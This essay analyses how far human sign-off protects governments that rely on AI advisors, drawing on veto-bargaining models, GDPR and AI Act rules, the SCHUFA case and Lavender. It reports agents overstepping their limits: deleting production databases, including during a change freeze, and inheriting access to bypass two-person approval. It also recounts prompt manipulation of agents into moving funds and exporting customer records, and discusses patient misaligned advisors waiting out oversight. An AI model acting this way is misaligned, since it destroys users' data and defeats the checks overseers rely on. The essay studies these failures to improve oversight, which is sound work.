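If c is 0.1, this factor is about 18, and the programme has a 95% chance of being good. So the risk of funding a bad one has risen from about one in 1,000 to one in 20.

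Buying AI models from different companies may not solve the problem, since those in the Japanese experiment came from three companies and still favoured the same party. Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) reports another political lean among chatbots, which could matter to foreign ministries that use them for briefings.

AI advisors that share a view may also draw people towards it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape to one another over 40 rounds. Before the game began, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than the humans'. In groups where a third of the members were agents, the agents supplied 61% of the words in the final descriptions, and humans moved towards the agents' language more than the agents moved towards theirs.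 Describing shapes is far from making policy, and the groups that were one-third agents agreed less in the end than all-human groups. But when three quarters of the members were agents, the groups reached strong agreement around the agents' concepts.

How many offices an AI advisor's lean affects depends on its cause. A faulty database misleads the offices that use it, and a tampered system prompt affects the offices that run under it. Flattery steers offices with opposing leaders towards different choices, although it can make like-minded governments more certain of a shared mistake. A model's own default, hidden loyalty or misaligned aim affects every office that uses the model, so a minister who asks another department for a second opinion may get advice with the same lean.

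## What a human veto still prevents

A decision-maker can still refuse to approve a harmful option, whatever makes an AI advisor lean towards it. How much this protects her depends largely on the *default outcome*, meaning what happens if she refuses. A health minister who rejects a new screening programme keeps existing services, but if she rejects an emergency budget, she may have to close hospitals.

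### What she will accept rather than refuse

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analysed this problem for local public spending. In its model, an official called the *agenda setter*, who wants to spend as much as possible, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the setter can't change.

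The same reasoning works for a single minister. Suppose she thinks the right level of spending on a programme is 5, and she dislikes overspending as much as underspending. Her advisor wants the highest figure it can get. She will accept any proposal at least as close to 5 as the default, which is the level of spending if she refuses. If the default is 4, the advisor can obtain 6. If it is 0, the advisor can obtain 10. For any default d between 0 and 5, the advisor can obtain 10 − d.

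At 10, the minister is five points above her ideal, which is as bad for her as being five points below it. Her veto has guaranteed only that she does no worse than if she had refused the plan. She could do better by sending it back and asking for 5, as real ministers often do, but on an unfamiliar subject she may not know what to ask for.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that the old bridge's condition shouldn't affect how much to spend. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a sum that they all consider too high.

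Requiring approval for more decisions can increase the agenda setter's power. Romer and Rosenthal show that a large majority of voters may be better off if the setter can levy some tax without asking them, because the fallback if they reject a proposal is then no longer zero. They thought that "zero-base" budgeting, which would make agencies justify their entire budgets every few years, might strengthen agencies whose programmes nobody wanted to lose. Similarly, a rule that an AI-planned service must stop unless the minister renews it every month gives more leverage to whoever drafts the renewal.

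A veto therefore protects a decision-maker against proposals that she can recognise as worse than refusing, and it protects her less as the consequences of refusing get worse. A department that comes to depend on its advisor moves its default closer to 0. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose moving it back. Their untested design for armed forces lets staff reject an AI's output without breaking the workflow and includes a reduced mode for when a model is unavailable. If such a fallback raised the default from 0 to 3, the most the minister's advisor could obtain would fall from 10 to 7.

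Voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model know the default, but a minister may rely on her advisor to tell her what will happen if she refuses. If her ideal is 5 and the true default is 4, an advisor who convinces her that the default is 0 can get her to accept 10. That leaves her five points from her ideal, when refusing would have left her one point away, so her veto no longer guarantees her an outcome at least as good as the default.

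An advisor can gain from persuasion even if the minister knows the default and reasons correctly. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer who can commission evidence about which policy would be best for the person with the veto, who doesn't know this at the start. Suppose the default is no change in spending, and the best change for the minister is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. She accepts any increase up to twice her expected ideal, which is 0, so she refuses every increase. The advisor then commissions a study that reveals only whether the best change is above zero. Half the time the study finds that it is, so her expected ideal rises to 5 and she accepts an increase of 10.

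Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier models underestimated the proposer's power, particularly when the two sides start far apart. The study would not help the advisor if both sides were certain to want some increase.

A minister is harder to exploit if her advisor can't predict what she will refuse. According to *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), a proposer who can't predict this may do best to offer a menu of options, and the menu leaves out very little if a veto is a serious enough threat. But an AI advisor that has seen years of a minister's decisions and discussed her doubts with her may know almost exactly what she will refuse, and so have less reason to offer her a choice.

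### No action at machine speed

A rule that only people can put decisions into effect lets them block particular proposals, and it also slows the process to a speed at which they can react. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents from two public databases by how the interaction between people and an AI system broke down. In 60 incidents this protection was missing, and people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of those, the system was acting with a high degree of autonomy. The databases contain only publicly reported incidents, so these counts don't show how common such failures are.

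A coding agent on a routine task deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another case, a director at Meta watched an agent delete messages from her inbox and could not stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had deleted more than 200 emails. An advisor with the same faults could only have recommended the deletions, and a person would have had a chance to question them first.

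An experiment with AI agents suggests that blocking actions can limit damage even when a system's judgement stays poor. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that had done a task correctly and were then falsely accused of making a mistake. Many accepted the accusation and damaged their own work. One remedy blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited checkable evidence or a user confirmed a second time. It reduced the damage by about 72%, although the agents still accepted many of the false accusations. This remedy is only partly comparable to a human veto, because an agent could proceed by citing evidence, without a person's approval.

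### No direct use of stolen access

An attacker who takes over an AI advisor controls what it tells people but can't use it to move money or change records. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who reached the dashboard of an AI trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it transfer about $106,200 in cryptocurrency. Nobody saw the queued instructions until the money had gone. If the AI had only been able to give advice, the attacker would have had to get a person to approve the transfer.

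A human veto doesn't protect secrets. In one incident, somebody got a financial firm's AI agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. An advisor that can read such records might reveal them in an answer without a minister having to sign anything.

A human veto also works only if the system cannot act without approval. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the requirement. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Telling a system not to act is even weaker protection. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on changes.

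### Toy calculation: a plan that needs fifty approvals

An advisor that can't act has to mislead somebody at every step that needs approval. Suppose a harmful plan needs 50 approvals, and at each one there is a 5% chance that the official notices something wrong and raises the alarm. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody raises the alarm is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The table shows how this probability changes with the number of approvals and the chance of exposure at each one.

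| Approvals needed | Plan survives if each has a 5% chance of exposing it | Plan survives if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, uses similar reasoning to argue that very large conspiracies soon fail, because any member can expose them. He estimated the risk from three real scandals, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users. To favour the conspirators, he used his lowest estimate, about a four-in-a-million chance each year that a given insider exposes the secret. At that rate, a secret shared by 50 insiders has only about a 0.02% chance of being exposed within a year.

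Unlike Grimes's insiders, officials whom an advisor has misled have no reason to keep quiet, but they also don't know there is anything to reveal. The 5% in the toy calculation therefore depends on how often they notice a problem, which a skilled advisor would try to reduce.

The people who carry out a decision can also refuse if they understand what it involves. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, notes that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, and argues that this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that leaders who replaced their personnel with loyal AI systems would no longer need human supporters. If a government automates both the advice and the execution, a plan that once needed 50 approvals may need only the minister's signature.

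### Refusal needs no proof

A minister can refuse a recommendation simply because it makes her uneasy, while a government usually needs evidence to dismiss an official or sue a supplier. This matters because even specialists may be unable to prove that an advisor has a harmful bias.

Suppose an official gains 1 by approving a proposal if the AI's advice is honest and loses 9 if it isn't, while refusing gains and loses nothing. She should refuse whenever she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the advice is dishonest, even though a court would need much stronger evidence to convict anyone. If she would lose 4 by refusing, she should approve unless that chance is above 50%. The same suspicion may therefore justify a refusal in one department but not in another that can't manage without the advisor.

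Offices can weaken this protection by making it more work to refuse than to agree. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) notes that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking people to document their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing.

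A minister also can't veto a proposal that never reaches her, so an advisor can still prevent action by keeping quiet.

### Records and named responsibility

Formal approval creates a record of who approved what and when. Investigators can use it to trace a bad decision to a fault in the briefing behind it, then look for other decisions the same fault affected. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), such records can also expose officials who aren't really checking, such as those who approve recommendations faster than anyone could read them or who never override the system.

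Forethought argues that AI systems should in principle be easier to audit than people, because they create records automatically and other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behaviour. But it notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data. Unless the government keeps its own logs, there may be nothing for an auditor to search.

An official who is named as responsible for a decision has a reason to read what she signs, and an insider who might tamper with the AI advisor has to consider that investigators could trace the change. It is less clear that records would deter a misaligned system. They also come too late to prevent an irreversible decision, though they may help prevent the next one.

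### Time for others to object

While a decision waits for human approval, other people have a chance to intervene. A finance ministry may question the cost, a legislator may ask for the evidence, and a court may suspend an order before anybody carries it out. Forethought counts the friction of a large bureaucracy as a limit on what leaders can do, and warns that AI could remove it. The delay helps much less when a decision is secret, because few people know about it and can object.

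### Toy calculation: three reviewers and one briefing

The people who might object also need information that the advisor hasn't shaped. Suppose three reviewers examine each proposal, and each misses half of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, 12.5% of the bad proposals (0.5³) get past all three.

Now suppose that all three read the same briefing from the AI advisor, and that it has a 60% chance of misleading them all. Otherwise, they judge independently as before. The probability that a bad proposal gets past everyone is then

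0.6 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.65.

This increase has two causes. First, the briefing makes each reviewer worse, so one reviewer alone would now miss 80% of bad proposals instead of 50%. If three such reviewers made their mistakes independently, they would let 51% through. The second cause, which adds the other 14 percentage points, is that the briefing misleads all three at the same time. Adding reviewers would hardly help, because even a hundred readers of this briefing would together miss at least 60% of bad proposals.

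### Which causes of a lean the veto protects against

The table compares how well each protection works against the different causes of a lean. Its third column assumes crude tampering, such as a hidden instruction that produces obviously odd advice. The last column covers a patient advisor, which behaves well until a few important decisions come up, either because it is misaligned or because an insider gave it a hidden loyalty. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

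| Protection | Random error | Default from training | Crude tampering | Patient advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action at machine speed | Strong | Weak: the extra time rarely reveals it | Strong | Weak: it can wait |
| Each harmful step needs a human to be misled | Strong: some errors are obvious | Weak: each step looks reasonable | Strong | Strong for long plans, weak for short ones |
| Refusal needs no proof | Strong | Weak: little arouses suspicion | Strong | Weak until somebody is suspicious |
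| Records and named responsibility | Strong for repeated errors | Moderate: a pattern may emerge over many cases | Strong | Weak: the evidence may come too late |
| Time for others to object | Strong | Weak if they use the same model | Strong | Moderate if they have other sources |
| No direct use of stolen access | Not relevant | Not relevant | Strong | Moderate: it must still persuade someone |

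The human veto's strong ratings against random error assume that somebody reads the advice with some care. Its ratings are mostly weak against a default the advisor learned in training, but such a default may do little harm, since an advisor that always prefers one reasonable method isn't trying to reach a bad outcome.

A patient AI advisor might need humans to approve only three plausible decisions. If each decision had a 1% chance of exposing the advisor, it would succeed about 97% of the time. A veto therefore protects much better against a plan to take over a country's power grid, which would probably take many steps, than against an attempt to influence the award of one defence contract.

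### Whether a weak veto is worse than none

Some critics think a veto that stops few harmful proposals does more harm than good, because it makes people feel safe. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policy documents and argues that most evidence shows people can't provide the oversight these policies expect. Officials then adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have rejected. Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of such reassurances "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) refers to "fictional human oversight".

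Human approval can also shift blame away from the people who chose the system. Police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies that produced the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the companies had much more control than the detective who received the match over whether the police used it.

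*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, adds that human review suits narrow tools better than general-purpose AI. An officer can judge whether a narrow tool's output makes sense in a case she knows. If an AI has done the whole analysis, checking it properly takes the time and expertise that the AI was supposed to save. An office that promises both full savings and full human review is therefore probably failing to deliver one of them.

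These critics are right that a veto can do net harm. If a veto stops a share v of harmful proposals, it leaves an office worse off only if false confidence multiplies the number of harmful proposals by more than 1/(1 − v). A reviewer who stops half of them is worth having unless the number more than doubles. But Claude Code's users stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and at that rate a 16% increase in harmful proposals would cancel the benefit. An office that bought a much riskier system because a person would be checking it could easily see a larger increase.

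Whether to keep a weak veto also depends on the alternative. If an office would otherwise not use the AI at all, false confidence may be a good reason to reject the whole arrangement. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* recommends improving or abandoning any algorithm that policymakers wouldn't trust without frequent human overrides. If the office would otherwise let the AI act alone, removing the veto would usually make things worse. Wang and colleagues found that agents can skip an approval step or inherit the approver's authority. They also found that the step may be missing for the one operation that matters, and that approvers can start approving requests without scrutiny. They argue against treating approval steps as complete protection, but not against having them.

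An approver who signs everything without reading it still provides some protection. The AI advisor can't transfer money by itself, its proposals have to wait for her signature, and each approval leaves a record. But she provides none of the protection that depends on noticing a bad proposal. Her office could truthfully tell the public that the advisor has no access to the payment system, but it would have no grounds to say that a person checks the advisor's reasoning.

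Confidence in human review is sometimes justified. Allegheny County defended its child-welfare tool by saying that workers would use their discretion, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the workers did catch many of its faulty scores. But that evidence came from an accidental technical fault, not a planned test. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently, and whether they can change outcomes. If an office learned that its reviewers stopped only one harmful proposal in seven, it would have much less reason to feel safe.

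## Rules that require human sign-off, and how they have worked

Several laws and military policies require a person to make or approve a decision that software has prepared. Some require only that a person be involved, so an approver who signs everything without reading it would satisfy them. Under others, it matters whether that person could have decided differently, or how far the software's output determined the decision.

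### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them and lays down safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give her view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

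Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank could try to avoid it by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal its software produces, then claiming that a human decided. European data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in 2017. According to Burns Media's summary, a rubber-stamp approval does not take a decision outside Article 22. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

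European judges faced a similar problem before the GDPR existed. Biltgen (2024), a judge at the Court of Justice of the European Union, described one such case in a speech on automated decisions. Spain had refused to admit two non-EU nationals married to EU citizens because Germany had entered alerts about them in the Schengen Information System, a database that European police and border guards share. The alerts gave no reasons. The Court ruled in 2006 that Spain should have checked whether either man was a genuine threat before turning him away. Human officials had made both refusals, but they had relied on database entries they could not explain.

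A Dutch court took the same approach to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the company had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. Uber had to produce evidence of what its reviewers did, not just that it employed them. The penalties can now be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

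### How a credit score became a decision

The most important ruling on Article 22 concerns a company that only gave advice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman known in the case as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only sent information to its partners, who made the decisions.

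SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, was in much the same position as an AI advisor, since only the bank had formal authority to grant or refuse a loan. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) nevertheless treats the score itself as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that somebody will repay.
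2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Software produced the score, so this was not in dispute.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The result depended largely on which act the Court examined. It examined the score, which is calculated without human involvement, so the conduct of the bank's employees mattered only as evidence of how much weight the score carried. If the Court had examined the bank's refusal, it would have had to ask what the employees did, and genuine deliberation by them would have taken the refusal outside Article 22.

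The Court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank would have to explain the logic but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. Companies could then escape Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another sign off on the decision. The Court instead imposed the duty on the firm whose score usually determined the outcome, in effect following real authority rather than formal authority.

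Some lawyers find the Court's reasoning weaker than its result. Verfassungsblog (2023) calls it debatable whether a score is a decision at all, and notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* adds that the score's effect depends mainly on how much weight lenders give it. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only information at another, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it.

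A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications with low scores and refuses 970. The score changed about 10 outcomes if staff would have refused 960 without seeing it, but about 370 if they would have refused only 600. The refusal rate is 97% either way. To tell these cases apart, a regulator would need to know what staff decide without a score, and the judgment doesn't require that comparison.

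### What followed the judgment

The ruling came more than five years after OQ complained to the regional data-protection authority, and it sent her case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which still had to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates how companies use a score, not how an agency produces one.

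The law firm Matheson thinks the principle could extend beyond credit to companies that supply automated assessments for recruitment, healthcare or insurance, if their clients rely heavily on those assessments. According to a narrower reading in a commentary on Mondaq, Article 22's rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person at the bank makes the final loan decision and really deliberates over it, so nominal sign-off would not be enough.

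In a later case, a customer could not get a mobile phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, had rated her as a bad risk. The agency refused to explain its method, citing trade secrecy. According to an account on Mondaq, the CJEU confirmed that people in her position are entitled to all relevant information about how software used their data to reach a result. PwC Legal says the two rulings were among the legal pressures that led SCHUFA to change its scoring in 2026, and advises lenders to provide "genuine human intervention".

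An explanation helps the customer more than it helps the reviewer. A customer who learns that a debt she never had lowered her score can prove the mistake. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, argues that explainable AI is essential to meeting the transparency duties that accompany Article 22. But explanations do not reliably stop people from deferring to a system, so a bank could explain its scores perfectly while its staff kept following them.

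In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban. The member states seem to have resisted. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text had dropped the redesign of Article 22.

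The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to agree its own in February, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says that any part of the text could still change before the institutions reach a deal. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals. If a hospital's software chose which patients to invite for screening, a patient might be able to invoke the article. The health minister's decision to create the screening programme affects millions of people but does not evaluate any of them individually, so an AI advisor could settle that decision without Article 22 applying.

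### The AI Act's Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it, particularly where a system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

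Article 14 requires much more than a signature, and it treats advice as potentially as risky as action. But making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, and training did not prevent that bias among the physicians in Pakistan. The duty also falls mainly on manufacturers, who can comply by supplying a clear display, good instructions and an override button. The Act sets no standard for how often an attentive reviewer would be expected to press that button.

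A stricter provision applies when software identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical trait. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, but EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Such an exemption would cover users like the Detroit police, who arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match.

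The Act also has an exception that fits poorly with the SCHUFA judgment. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, recruitment, exam marking and parts of policing. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions, for instance because it performs only a "preparatory task". The CJEU refused to treat a credit score as merely preparatory, and the Act similarly denies the exception to any system that profiles individuals. But a tool that selects and summarises evidence for an official might qualify if it doesn't profile anyone. The Greenfields trial suggests that such preparation can greatly influence an outcome.

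The list has no general entry for advice on government policy, so it probably would not cover an AI advisor that briefed the minister on national screening. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Many of the most consequential decisions therefore fall outside it.

No one knows how well Article 14 works, because it does not yet apply to high-risk AI systems. Legislators postponed the duties for these systems partly because the technical standards for meeting them were not ready. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the agreement the EU institutions reached in May 2026. Under the amendment, in force since July, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

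### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Military rules on human approval have had a harder test. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation of an Israeli army system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The officers said Lavender rated how likely each Gaza resident was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one stage it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

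A human approved each target. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, handled dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks and a female target meant Lavender had made a mistake. The officers said they did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had marked someone. The army had reportedly approved Lavender's wide use after checking several hundred names by hand and finding the system right about 90% of the time.

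If that sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. At 20 seconds each, one person could review the entire list in about 206 hours. At an hour each, the review would take 20 people a year. An army that wants a list that long quickly has in effect already decided to do little checking, whatever its rules require of each officer.

The army denied the central claims. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. Both accounts could be partly true, because officers under pressure may not carry out the independent examination that the rules require.

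Later reporting supports parts of the investigation. The Guardian found a recording of a 2023 talk in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups from known ones. His account is hard to reconcile with the army's description of a mere database, although he also said that people made the final decisions. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that the army had loosened its rules at the start of the war and let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike on a militant, a figure similar to the one +972's sources had given.

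The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer's account of his own work, and none of this confirms it. Other units may have been more careful. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many they rejected would settle the question, but the army has not published any.

The law of armed conflict requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is not civilian. This standard concerns the quality of the check, so a human approver's presence alone does not meet it. The word "feasible" weakens the standard, since a commander can argue that a fast-moving war leaves no time for more checking. Policies on autonomous weapons may not help either. The US directive on them, as revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it governs weapons, not programs that propose names to an analyst.

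Wei and Shu consider a "human in the loop" an inadequate safeguard for military AI. They would also let staff see which model, version and data produced an output, and automatically send doubtful or high-stakes cases to more senior people. Lavender's reviewers, as +972 described them, had neither safeguard. Wei and Shu also raise a risk that sign-off rules seldom mention, which is that a supplier's model update can change what the system recommends, and the person approving the recommendations may have no way of knowing.

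### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments' clearest promises of human control concern nuclear weapons, but they differ in how much of the decision they cover. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

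The American and Chinese wording covers only formal authority. It would allow AI to monitor the sensors, judge whether an attack is under way, estimate how long the president has to respond and rank the options, as long as a person gives the order. The 2022 wording goes further because it also covers actions that inform the decision. But it doesn't define which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could mean anything from checking the sensor data to reading out a summary.

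The warning stage can matter as much as the order to launch. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, doubted that a real attack would involve so few and correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Petrov had no power to launch anything and influenced the outcome only through what he reported. A pledge that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons would allow a government to replace an officer in his role with software.

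Software in that role could mislead a president without being faulty or misaligned. If one alarm in a thousand is real, and a system judges 99% of alarms correctly, about 91% of its attack reports will still be false. A president with ten minutes to decide who hears that the system is "99% accurate" could easily believe that a reported attack is almost certainly real.

Armed forces still have good reasons to want AI at this stage. It could combine more sources than a duty officer can follow, catch false alarms that people would miss and give leaders more time to think. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions, which leaves it the role of advising the humans who do.

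These commitments are also fragile. Neither is a treaty or provides for inspections, and Russia joined neither. Biden left office two months after his statement with Xi. In a defence act of December 2024, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. This declaration covers how an order is carried out but barely addresses how the president came to give it. Outsiders have no record to judge any of these promises by, because governments keep their warning and command systems secret.

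### Comparing the tests

These rules use at least five different tests of whether a human is really deciding.

| Test | Where it appears | What can pass it |
|---|---|---|
| A human is present | The literal wording of Article 22; the US–China statement | An approver who signs everything unread |
| The human can override the system | AI Act, Article 14 | A power that nobody uses |
| The human has the time and competence to judge | Data-protection guidelines and the AI Act, for competence only | A skilled reviewer whose only information comes from the advisor |
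| The human's review demonstrably affects results | The Amsterdam ruling on Uber | A reviewer who overrides the wrong cases |
| The system's output does not usually settle the outcome | The SCHUFA judgment | An advisor that settles only a few important cases |

Surprisingly, none of the civilian rules sets a minimum time for a review. Lavender's reviewers were trained intelligence officers who could reject any name, so they would have met requirements for competence and authority. By their own account, they lacked time for the reviews and a reason to spend it on them.

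Override records are mainly useful when they show no overrides. Suppose an advisor makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and reviewers have a 50% chance of catching each error. They should override about ten, and the chance that they override none is about one in a million. An office with no overrides on record therefore has either a nearly perfect advisor or reviewers who are not checking, and it should find out which. A record with ten overrides is less conclusive, because reviewers may have rejected good advice all ten times.

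The SCHUFA test comes closest to measuring real authority, because it is based on how the advice affects the outcome. It might also be the only one of the five tests that would have detected what happened in the Greenfields trial. A regulator checking for a competent human with the power to override would have approved that arrangement.

But the SCHUFA test needs many similar cases. A court can ask what banks usually do with a low score because banks handle thousands of applications. A minister approves a national screening programme once, and a president may face a nuclear alarm once or never, so there is no usual outcome to examine. Strong influence is also sometimes acceptable, and for credit scores the Court attached duties to it. The lender or agency needs a legal basis, and the applicant can demand an explanation and a human review. A minister who follows her advisor's briefing has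 no comparable duty to disclose how far it determined her decision.

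## Ways to keep human judgment independent of the advisor

Even without a better law, an office can arrange its work so that the decision-maker has something to rely on that did not come from the AI advisor. This might be the answer she reached before consulting it, a rival's argument, a list of choices the advisor never mentioned, or a colleague who can still do the analysis by hand. All of these take time or money, and a misaligned or compromised advisor may get around them once it learns how they work.

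### Answering before seeing the advice

People who see a recommendation before deciding have to tell good advice from bad, which people do poorly. *Beyond AI advice* examines a rule that doesn't require this skill. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

Let h be the probability that a person judges a case correctly and a the probability that the AI does. If their errors are independent, the rule gives the right answer with probability

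ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a.

For someone who answers, sees the AI's advice and can then switch, the probability is

ha + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)aH,

where H is how often she switches when the AI would correct her mistake, and F is how often she switches when she was right and the AI is wrong. The two results are equal if H and 1 − F both equal h. To match the rule, then, she has to judge the AI's corrections as well as a fresh colleague would judge the case itself.

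People in the paper's data fell well short of that, accepting 34% of the AI's correct corrections and resisting 80% of its wrong ones. If a person working alone is right 80% of the time (h = 0.8) and the AI is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9), people who behave this way will be right 84.5% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the rule.

The paper uses signal detection theory to separate two reasons for the shortfall. A person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Their general reluctance to take advice is c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2. The pooled rates give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, whereas matching the rule in the example would require a d′ of 1.68 and a c of zero, so the participants were both bad at recognising good advice and too reluctant to take advice.

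The rule beat AI advice in all ten existing datasets analyzed in the paper, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The datasets contain over 41,000 human answers to questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. When people were also given explanations of the AI's reasoning, the rule still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. The three it lost all came from a task on fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people did barely better than guessing.

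The rule's main drawback is that it requires a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases. An office can save its best people for these disagreements. When the weakest third of first judges had a strong tiebreaker, the results were 17 points more accurate than when the same people received AI advice.

The rule does about 12 points worse than advice when the AI is wrong. People and AI systems tend to fail on the same hard cases, so tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time. The rule still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. On the paper's figures, this advantage would disappear if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

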